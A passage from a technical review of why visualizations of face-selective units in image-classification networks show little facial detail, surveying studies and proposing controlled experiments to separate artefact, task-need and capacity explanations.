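If the same holds for ImageNet networks, facial detail is a good candidate for packing, because it is unimportant for nearly all the labels and most photographs contain no face. But noses, eyes and brows always appear together, and packing works worst for features that do. It also becomes hard to tell the need explanation from the spread-out variant of the artefact explanation, because an unimportant detail would be both weakly represented and invisible in pictures of single units.

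### Sixteen units out of 512

The best measurements of how face detail spreads over units come from a network trained to identify people. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) fed this network 22,357 photographs of 3,531 people and recorded the 512 units of its next-to-last layer. They then removed units at random and measured how well the rest could match photographs of the same person.

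They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the network's responses to two photographs of one person are more similar than its responses to two photographs of different people. The AUC was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. Which units they kept made little difference.

An AUC of 0.95 is less impressive for finding one person in a crowd. If a stranger's photograph outranks the correct match 5% of the time, an average of about 176 out of 3,530 strangers will rank above the correct match. Sixteen units carry a lot of information about identity, but far too little to identify a specific person.

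Each unit contributed something different. When Parde and colleagues correlated the units' responses, 95% of the correlations were smaller than 0.17, which rules out the possibility that many units produced these results by repeating the same few useful cues. On average, differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response. Chance alone would produce about 16%, because there were only about six photographs per person.

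Gender and viewpoint were spread more thinly.

| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that carry significant information | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Average share of a unit's variation explained | 69% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Read-out from all 512 units | AUC close to 1 | 91.1% correct | Within 7.35 degrees |

With so many photographs, a unit could pass the significance test for gender even if gender explained only 0.07% of its variation. Such a unit would hardly count as a gender detector, and its preferred image would not show whether the network represents gender. But all 512 units together identified gender correctly nine times out of ten. Reading out viewpoint depended on having even more of the units. It needed nearly half of them to work well, and with 32 it was no better than guessing.

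Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning in such a layer lies in directions (weighted combinations of units) and that single units mix identity, gender and viewpoint. They studied only the top of the network, and viewpoint may be easier to find in lower layers. *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups* found units selective for viewpoint in the middle layers of a face-recognition network.

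Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found that some units in a face-recognition network were selective for particular identities and also helped to distinguish new faces. Manipulating the network showed that these units mattered for recognition. This need not contradict Parde and colleagues, because every unit can contribute to the code for identity while some contribute more than others.

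It is uncertain how far these findings apply to object-trained networks. Parde's network was trained to compute identity, so identity dominated every unit. Facial detail in an ImageNet network may be more like viewpoint in Parde's network, a by-product that no label rewarded. Viewpoint was very hard to detect in any single unit but could be read from the whole layer.

### What sparse autoencoders have found

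If features are directions, researchers need a way of finding the directions. Sparse autoencoders are the most popular one. For the activations h at one position in a layer, the version that Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used computes

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns h into a much longer list of candidate features, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from those few. Training adjusts the weights W and constants b until ĥ is close to h. Since only a few features can be active at once, training tends to make each one represent something that occurs as a unit in photographs.

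Bozoukov kept 32 features from a list of candidates 16 times as long as the layer's list of channels, which comes to 8,192 candidates for the 512 channels in block 4c of InceptionV1. The method had already worked in the network's early blocks, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used it to find curve detectors that examining single units does not reveal, and to split some mixed units into simpler features.

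Bozoukov found many features that detect animals in the later blocks. Two features in 4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed a feature in 4c that detects animal faces. The 4c feature contributes to features in 4d for dogs with fluffy white fur and for dog legs. Olah and colleagues traced a similar sequence through single units, where detectors for mirrored views are followed by one that accepts both.

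Human faces are missing from the features he reports. This doesn't show that the network has none, because he was studying how features divide between the network's parallel branches and gave examples instead of a full list. He also trained on the ten positions in each photograph with the strongest overall activity, which might not often include smooth skin.

Bozoukov describes the feature visualizations in these blocks as very abstract, and relied on photographs to interpret them. Finding the right direction evidently doesn't guarantee a clear picture of it, which casts more doubt on the idea that combinations of units will reveal hidden detail.

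Sparse autoencoders can also fail to separate things that a network can tell apart. hugofry trained one on a CLIP transformer, and the autoencoder's dog features mixed many breeds. But CLIP labels about three quarters of ImageNet correctly without training on it, so it can distinguish breeds to some extent. Similarly, if a search for face features found only a general "face" feature, the activations might still distinguish one face from another.

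### One network for people and objects

To test whether networks could carry more face detail than they do, Dobs and colleagues trained a third VGG16 on both objects and faces. Its layers had to handle 2,137 labels, 423 for objects and 1,714 for people.

The dual-task network was about as accurate as the two specialists, each of which used a whole VGG16 for a single task. Under the capacity explanation, it should have done worse at one task or the other.

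To see how the network handled both faces and objects, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters in each layer by how much removing them hurt face recognition, then ranked them again for object recognition. They removed the top filters from one ranking at a time and tested the network on both tasks. In the early layers, this harmed both. In later layers, removing the top face filters harmed face recognition much more than object recognition, and the reverse was true for the top object filters. The architecture did not impose this division. Networks trained on objects together with other kinds of categories also divided, to varying degrees.

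The same kind of experiment gives a different result when the network hasn't been trained to recognize people. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removing the face-selective units from a network trained without labels most impaired its recognition of several dog breeds and of categories whose photographs contain people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". These units also matter for recognizing objects, so the name "face units" is only partly accurate. The dual-task network seems to have developed more specialized units because it was trained to recognize people.

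Limited capacity is a poor explanation for missing face detail in VGG16. The object-trained version lacked good identity information, but an identical architecture learned it with little loss elsewhere. This argument has a gap, because the networks learned 423 object categories rather than ImageNet's full 1,000, so objects took up less capacity than they would in a standard network.

Metz and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, though with large transformers already trained on huge image collections. They trained these models further on four tasks at once: objects, sharp faces, low-quality faces and whole bodies. Each update added up the corrections from batches of all four, so that training on one task would not overwrite the others. With a version that balanced the tasks equally, EVA-02's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 98.8% on LFW and from 67.0% to 85.9% on CP-LFW, while its ImageNet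 accuracy fell from 89.9% to 89.1%.

The 0.8-point loss is small, but it could support a strict version of the capacity explanation. PetalFace, a specialist, also stayed ahead on both face tests, with 99.6% and 93.2%. But people score 81.2% on CP-LFW, so by human standards the combined network had learned more than enough identity detail.

Metz and colleagues' four-task network did not split into separate parts as clearly as the dual-task VGG16. The four tasks occupied separable regions of the final layer but shared most of their features. When Metz and colleagues kept only the directions along which the activations for one task varied most, fewer than 100 were enough to perform any of the other tasks almost as well as before. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because one removed filters and the other projected activations. Either way, identity needed surprisingly little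 space of its own, which Parde's result with 16 units also suggests.

### Smaller networks and more faces

The final layer needs little capacity, though. Computing a clean measure of identity from pixels takes many earlier layers, and an older network might not have enough. VGG-S, the network auduno visualized, has five convolutional layers, while VGG16 has 13. Results from deeper networks can't show that VGG-S had the capacity for both faces and 1,000 kinds of object.

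A shallow network can learn faces when it is trained only on them. *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* tested an AlexNet, also with five convolutional layers, that had learned face recognition from scratch. After further training on the new faces and objects, it reached 64.7%, almost the same as the object-trained VGG-16. That is too low for passport checks, but it suggests that depth alone doesn't rule out identity detail. It is still unknown how an AlexNet would do if it had to learn both face and object recognition, and that case matters most for whether classifiers learn only blob-like faces.

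When the architecture has room for detail, how much it learns depends on the faces it trains on. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* varied the number of people in the training set and the number of photographs of each. Increasing either contributed to two human-like effects: extra difficulty with upside-down faces and with faces from an unfamiliar group. The paper also cites networks trained on upside-down faces, which do better with those than with upright ones. An ImageNet network trains on photographs of many people, but no labels indicate which photographs show the same person, so it gets no training in matching different photographs of one person.

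### Pictures from networks that need faces

If networks learn only as much facial detail as their task requires, their preferred images should be more detailed when the task requires more information about faces. Published pictures give some support for this. Face detection is the least demanding of these tasks.

The face detector in the open-source library dlib is a CNN trained only to find faces, not to recognize them. A developer who converted it for use with PyTorch visualized its filters by searching for images that activated them. Each search took 900 steps, randomly rotating the image by up to 30 degrees at each step. Images for filters in the last convolutional layer tended to show several faces. Images for filters in the layer before often showed a single face, and repeated searches on the same filter produced different poses and expressions.

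Random rotations can't produce a face, so the pictures show that a network can learn how the parts of a face are arranged without having to tell people apart, as long as it has to separate faces from everything else. Dlib's training also penalizes the network for responding to a face that is off-centre in its window, which should encourage it to learn where those parts go. Searches for images that gave a low response often produced faces too, but away from the centre.

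The selection favoured faces, however, because the developer tried several methods until one produced them and showed selected filters. The developer also mentions that some filters did not correspond to faces at all. Maximizing the response at the centre instead of over the whole channel also made a difference. The same method applied to VGG-S might have produced something better than a blob.

Training a network to identify people rewards more facial detail, but pictures of its single units need not become any clearer. Parde and colleagues think such pictures are of limited value at the top of the network, because the units there no longer correspond to places in the image and each one mixes many attributes. A unit that carries a little information about everyone's identity does not represent any particular face.

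CLIP learns from captions, so it benefits from representing who someone is, how they look and what they are famous for. Goh and colleagues found units in its convolutional models for a few public figures, for age and gender, for moustaches, and for dozens of emotions. But most of the people CLIP recognizes have no unit of their own. It represents Mike Pence, for example, partly through a weak response from the Donald Trump unit. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* gives a similar example with places. CLIP can often identify a photograph as taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit.

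The person units don't necessarily depend on faces either. The picture for the Jesus unit shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary, and the Hitler unit's includes swastikas and a salute. The unit for surprise responds even when most of the face is hidden. The units reflect training on captions, which rewards recognizing a person's whole cultural setting.

Some of CLIP's most face-like pictures also had help. Goh and colleagues trained a linear read-out on the network's lower layers to separate face photographs from other images, and used its weights w to steer the search towards faces:

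f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the lower layer's activations, f turns them into the response of the chosen unit, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. If the unit doesn't respond to eyes at all, the gradient ∇f is zero for eye features, and the extra term adds no reward for drawing them. If the unit responds to eyes slightly, with a gradient of 0.1, and the read-out gives eyes a weight of 5, their total reward rises from 0.1 to about 0.6. Steering therefore can't easily create a response to eyes, but it can make them the main feature of the picture even when the unit responds to them only slightly.

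| Training task | What it rewards in a face | What the pictures show | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories | At most, that a person is present | Some recognizable faces, with little evidence of correct configuration | Mostly blurring, or searches over waves |
| Face detection (dlib) | The layout and position of a face | Whole faces in various poses | Random rotations, selected filters |
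| Matching captions (CLIP) | Identity, expression and associations | Particular people, often with symbols or settings | Ordinary searches, some steered towards faces |

Visible detail seems to increase from the first row to the second, where the task requires detecting a face but not identifying the person. From the second row to the third, the kind of detail changes more than the amount. However, the method also differs in every row, and no one has made all three sets of pictures with the same search, the same number of steps and a rule for choosing the units. The measurements on VGG16 avoid this weakness because they compare networks that differ only in their training task.

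## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Published studies of face units usually differ in several ways at once, including architecture, training photographs and visualization method. A more decisive experiment would train networks that differ in one thing at a time and apply the same tests to all of them. No one appears to have run this experiment in full, but researchers have tried most of its parts.

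### Networks that differ in one thing

Gupta and Dobs came close with their five copies of VGG16, which learned different tasks from one collection of photographs. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six VGG16 networks, including one on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Neither study blurred faces or varied the size of the network. A fuller set could look like this:

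| Network | Training photographs | Labels | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ImageNet | 1,000 objects | Half, normal and double |
| Blurred faces | ImageNet with blurred faces | 1,000 objects | Normal |
| Blurred elsewhere | ImageNet with equally large blurred patches away from faces | 1,000 objects | Normal |
| Objects and "face" | ImageNet plus portraits | 1,000 objects and one label for all faces | Normal |
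| Objects and people | ImageNet plus the same portraits | 1,000 objects and a name for each person | Half, normal and double |

Xu et al. and Baek et al. also changed the training photographs, but they removed the ones with faces instead of blurring the faces. Blurring keeps the number of photographs the same, but it can also hide parts of objects. Testing the network trained with blurred patches elsewhere would show roughly how much that matters.

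Training a network to identify people gives it new photographs as well as new labels. To separate the two effects, a second network can be trained on the same portraits with one label for all faces. If it lacks detail that the first network has, the portraits alone were not enough to produce that detail.

Width is the number of channels in each layer. Doubling it in the later layers of VGG16, from 512 to 1,024, raises the weights per layer from about 2.4 million (9 × 512 × 512) to 9.4 million. If units are in short supply, a half-width network should lose more object accuracy than wider ones when it also has to name people. Dobs and colleagues found almost no loss at normal width, but they used only 423 object categories.

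Guo and colleagues trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights, which helps to separate the effect of a task from the effect of the starting weights. Training three copies of all nine versions would take 27 runs.

Face units must be chosen by the same rule in every network, including untrained copies of each width. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a statistical test labelled 14.6% of the units in one layer of an untrained AlexNet as selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures, so the rule should require units to pass the test on several sets, as Janini and Cichy did.

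### Calibrating the pictures

Researchers would make four pictures for each face unit, using a search with blurring, a search over waves, MACO, and a search with an image generator. People would then judge which level of face structure each picture shows, without knowing which network it came from. Each method adds or removes detail in its own way, so a fair comparison between networks would use pictures made by the same method.

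Geirhos and colleagues recommend checking every new visualization method by testing whether its images activate a network's layers the way photographs do. They warn that passing this check doesn't prove a method is reliable. A more direct check is to visualize a unit known to require facial detail. If the resulting image is also a blob, the method is failing to show detail that the unit requires.

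There is a precedent for building networks with known answers. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 recognition models that deliberately depend on something besides the object, such as a bird detector that prefers birds on beaches. Each combines an object detector with a second detector for the extra condition. If the object is present but the condition is not met, the model lowers its score by an adjustable amount. Li and colleagues used the models to test an AI agent that describes such dependencies in words, but the same idea could test pictures of face units. A planted face unit could compute

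u(x) = f(x) × (1 − d × (1 − e(x)))

where f(x) is the output of a face detector, e(x) runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the eyes are shaped, and d sets how much the unit depends on them. With d = 0.9, a clear face with f = 1 gives 1 if its eyes are well shaped and 0.1 if they are dark smudges. A method that draws smudges for this unit loses detail. With d = 0, the unit ignores the shape of the eyes, so a method that regularly draws sharp eyes for it is probably adding them. Both detectors have to change smoothly with the image, because a yes-or-no condition like the one in Li and colleagues' models gives a gradient search nothing to follow.

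In a more realistic test, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted dependencies inside a trained network, as they describe in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained a ResNet-50 further on some altered photographs until, for example, pasting a smiley emoji into any picture produced the label "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They planted 12 such triggers, made pictures with nine methods and asked 100 people per method to use the pictures to pick each trigger from eight options. The wave-based searches showed no convincing success. Pictures of hidden units helped less than pictures of the class score, and people chose correctly less than half the time even with the best method. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reused the 12 triggers and added four secret ones, and one entry set a new record by modifying an existing method.

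Visualizations can therefore miss a feature that a network demonstrably uses, as the artefact explanation requires. But a search for an image that gets the label "bullfrog" can produce a frog instead of a smiley. A fair test of facial detail would make the detail necessary for the label. One could teach a network two extra labels, one for portraits with round pupils and one for the same portraits with slit pupils. The score for "slit pupils" would then depend on a detail a few pixels wide. Repeating this with larger differences, up to the shape of the whole mouth, would show how fine a detail each visualization method can draw.

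Casper and colleagues note that planting a feature tends to create an unusually strong association, so planted features are probably easier to find than natural ones. A method that finds planted features could still miss detail that a network learned through ordinary training.

### Response curves for coarse and fine detail

Calibration matters less for tests that use photographs. One such test measures how a face unit's response depends on spatial frequency, the number of light and dark stripes that fit into a given width. Cycles per face is a convenient unit because it stays the same when the picture is enlarged. According to *Face Recognition in the Machine Reveals Properties of Human Face Recognition*, people recognize familiar faces best from a band centred on about 10 to 15 cycles per face. Torralba and Sinha found that detecting a face takes only about three. If a unit responds fully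 to faces with no detail finer than four cycles per face, its response probably does not depend on fine details such as the shape of the eyelids.

The simplest method is to blur the face more and more, but blur removes fine patterns only gradually. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* that pictures meant to contain only low frequencies can keep a good deal of the middle ones. In a face 100 pixels wide, a blur with a standard deviation of two pixels keeps 45% of the contrast at 10 cycles per face, so a unit could still respond to detail that the blur was meant to remove.

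Other methods isolate a band more cleanly. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* subtracts a strongly blurred copy of a picture from a weakly blurred one, which leaves only the frequencies in between. Shao and colleagues keep one band intact and scramble the positions of the waves outside it, so those frequencies aren't removed altogether.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to one band of spatial frequencies at a time and measured how much it took to lower accuracy to 50%. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. If a little noise in a band lowers accuracy a lot, the network depends on that band. For a face unit, one could measure how much noise halves its response. Cycles per face equal cycles per image multiplied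 by the fraction of the image's width that the face fills. If the face fills half the width, a band of 28 to 56 cycles per image is 14 to 28 cycles per face.

A face unit's response to fine frequencies may not mean it has learned facial detail, because CNNs use fine frequencies for nearly everything. Subramanian and colleagues tested 76 networks and found that they relied on a range of frequencies two to four times as wide as the range people use. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* found that units in ordinary CNNs prefer much higher frequencies than units in networks trained on blurred pictures. A face unit might respond to skin texture at 15 cycles per face and ignore the eyelids. Researchers therefore need to compare its frequency curve with those of other units in the same layer, and with its own responses to filtered pictures of skin.

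### Moving parts and blurring them in place

To tell whether a classifier responds to eyelids or to skin texture, the experimenter has to edit the facial parts themselves. One edit moves the eyes, nose and mouth to the wrong places without changing their shapes. Another replaces each part, in its original position, with a smooth patch of the same average colour. Together, these edits distinguish most of the levels of face structure.

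| What the unit detects | Parts moved | Parts smoothed in place |
|---|---|---|
| Skin or head outline | Little change | Little change |
| Isolated parts | Little change | Response falls |
| Coarse arrangement | Response falls | Little change |
| Configuration | Response falls | Response falls |

A unit that adds a signal for eye shape to a signal for arrangement would also respond less after either edit. Making both edits at once helps distinguish it from a unit that requires configuration. If the two added signals contribute equally, each edit alone halves the response and both together remove it. A unit that requires configuration would lose most of its response after either edit alone, and adding the other edit would make little further difference.

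Cutting and pasting leaves seams, which could lower the response on their own. The control is to cut out the parts and paste them back where they were. Small receptive fields can also make the results misleading, because a unit that covers only one eye will hardly respond when the mouth moves, even if later layers combine its output with information about the mouth. Unlike the scrambling experiments on animal silhouettes, which tested whole networks, this test would measure how sensitivity to arrangement changes from layer to layer.

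Strehle and colleagues made much finer edits to eye spacing and mouth height. Repeating those edits on the matched set would show how much of a network's sensitivity to spacing comes from learning to identify people.

### Reading out detail and removing it

A linear read-out can find detail that is spread over many units, but hair and background can help it to identify people.

Rendered faces would avoid that problem. Guo and colleagues used a computer model that builds a face from 199 numbers for shape and 199 for skin texture. An experimenter could use a linear read-out to estimate these numbers from each network's activations, then compare the estimates with the true values. However, they found that the networks that did best on rendered faces were not the ones that did best on realistic faces, so the test also needs tightly cropped photographs of people not in the training set.

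Doubling a layer's width also gives the read-out twice as many activations, which could raise its score even if training added nothing. The experiment should therefore use the same number of activations at every width and compare each score with the read-out's score on an untrained network of the same width.

Researchers can test whether a network uses its face units to name objects by switching those units off. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that this lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points for the ten worst-affected categories. Switching off scene-selective units hardly affected those ten, and switching off the same number of random units produced no comparable pattern. Wang and colleagues switched off random units in every layer of a face-recognition network and note that the losses build up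 from layer to layer, so it is safer to switch off units in one layer at a time.

Removing a unit can show that the network uses it, but not which part of the unit's information the network uses. A more precise test would leave the units in place and swap their activations. The network would process a photograph of a man in a bow tie, but its face units would get the activations they had for a copy with smoothed eyes, nose and mouth. If the "bow tie" score doesn't change, the network wasn't using any finer detail from those units for that label. Other units might still supply that detail, so the test should also swap larger groups of units.

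### Images on which the explanations disagree

Ordinary portraits are poor test images for some of these questions because they have both a coarse arrangement and correctly shaped parts. A unit that requires only the arrangement and one that requires both will respond alike. Guo and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their six networks with people's judgments of how different two faces look. With random frontal faces, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than any other.

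They then adjusted the faces to make the networks disagree. Treating each network in turn as the true source of the judgments, they changed the pairs of faces to increase

−exp(−10 × (own fit − best rival's fit))

where "own fit" is how well another copy of the same network predicts those judgments, and "best rival's fit" is how well the most successful different network does. The exponential puts most of the effort into cases where a rival fits better than the true source. With the adjusted faces, clear differences appeared.

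Across all the experiments, which involved 864 people, the ImageNet-trained network was one of the three best of the six networks, statistically tied with a network trained to identify people from photographs. Training on objects evidently makes a network sensitive to some of the differences people notice between faces. All six still fell well short of the best possible score.

For face units, the rivals could be two simple predictors. One, c(x), predicts the response from the brightness of facial regions, as Sinha's face-detection model does. The other, s(x), predicts it from the shapes and positions of the parts. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the most informative image is

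x* = argmax |c(x) − s(x)|

For an ordinary portrait, both predictions are close to 1, so the difference is close to 0. For three soft blobs, c is high and s is low. For a sharp photographic negative, c is low because light and dark are reversed, but s can be high.

This kind of search may find images that exploit quirks of the predictors. Guo and colleagues used a face detector to keep their realistic images face-like. They also simulated judgments with a third copy of each network and checked whether their analysis could identify which network had produced them. Planted face units could provide the same check here, since their behaviour is known.

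### Editing a photograph to excite a unit

Feature accentuation combines visualization with a photograph. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, start the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximize

a(τ(x)) − λ ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where a is the activation of the chosen unit, τ is a random crop with added noise, and h is the list of activations in another layer. The penalty, with strength λ, keeps the network's processing of the edited image close to its processing of the original. The choice of layer for h matters. Comparing raw pixels allowed only faint patterns, and using a late layer let new objects appear all over the picture. Early layers worked best, and exaggerated what was already there.

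A proposed test for faces starts with a portrait whose eyes have been smoothed, then searches for changes that increase a unit's activation, without an image generator that could supply the missing details. If the search adds lids and pupils, the unit probably responds to those details. If it only darkens the eye patches, coarse contrast may be enough to activate the unit.

Accentuated images of a class pass the check from Geirhos and colleagues. The activations they produce across the network's layers resemble those for photographs of the class even more than the photographs' activations resemble one another. But accentuated images can still mislead. Raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph produced bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the iguana. Sharpened eyes in a portrait would likewise show what could excite the unit more, not what excited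 it in the original. As a control, the same procedure should be applied to a unit with no connection to faces.

The benefit for human viewers was small. In a two-choice test about unusual images that activate a unit, people chose correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the unit's top photographs and 50.3% with no explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table concern the normal-width network trained on objects, unless the row names another.

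| Measurement | If artefact | If need | If capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a planted unit that requires detail, by the method that drew the blob | Blob | Detail | Detail |
| Pictures of face units, by a method that passed calibration | Detail | Coarse | Coarse |
| Face units' frequency curves | Fine facial detail matters | Coarse bands are enough | Coarse bands are enough |
| Parts smoothed in place | Response falls | Little change | Little change |
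| Accentuation of smoothed eyes | Eyes sharpen | Patches darken | Patches darken |
| Linear read-out of identity | High | Low, but above untrained | Low |
| Read-out after training on blurred faces | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Read-out after adding people | Little change | Rises, and object accuracy holds | Stays low, or object accuracy falls |
| Read-out at double width | Little change | Little change | Rises |
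| "Bow tie" score after swapping out fine detail | Either result | Little change | Little change |

Adding people and doubling the network's width are the only experiments that can distinguish the need explanation from the capacity explanation. The artefact explanation doesn't imply any particular "bow tie" score, because a network can represent detail without using it. If detail is spread thinly over many units, the single-unit tests would match the results in the need column, but the read-out would be high.

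The row on blurred faces is less certain than it looks, because a network might learn features from dogs' faces that also describe human faces. Its read-out would then stay accurate even though the network had never trained on a sharp human face.

Suppose a linear read-out must identify which of 100 new people is in a tightly cropped photograph. In this invented example, it is correct 12% of the time with an untrained network and 82% of the time with a network trained only on people. Accuracy differs by about three percentage points between copies of the same network.

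| Invented outcome | Objects | Objects and people | Objects, double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 75% | 77% | 76% |
| Need | 19% | 75% | 20% |
| Capacity | 19% | 26% | 47% |
| Mixed | 40% | 75% | 42% |

In the mixed outcome, the object-trained network has gained 28 of the 70 points that separate an untrained network from one trained on people. If pictures of its face units are blobs, but better-calibrated pictures or pictures of combined units show more detail, the artefact explanation is partly right. Training the network on people as well gains another 35 points. If object accuracy doesn't fall, the need explanation is also partly right. Doubling the width adds only two points, less than the difference between copies, so a shortage of units would explain little of the missing detail.
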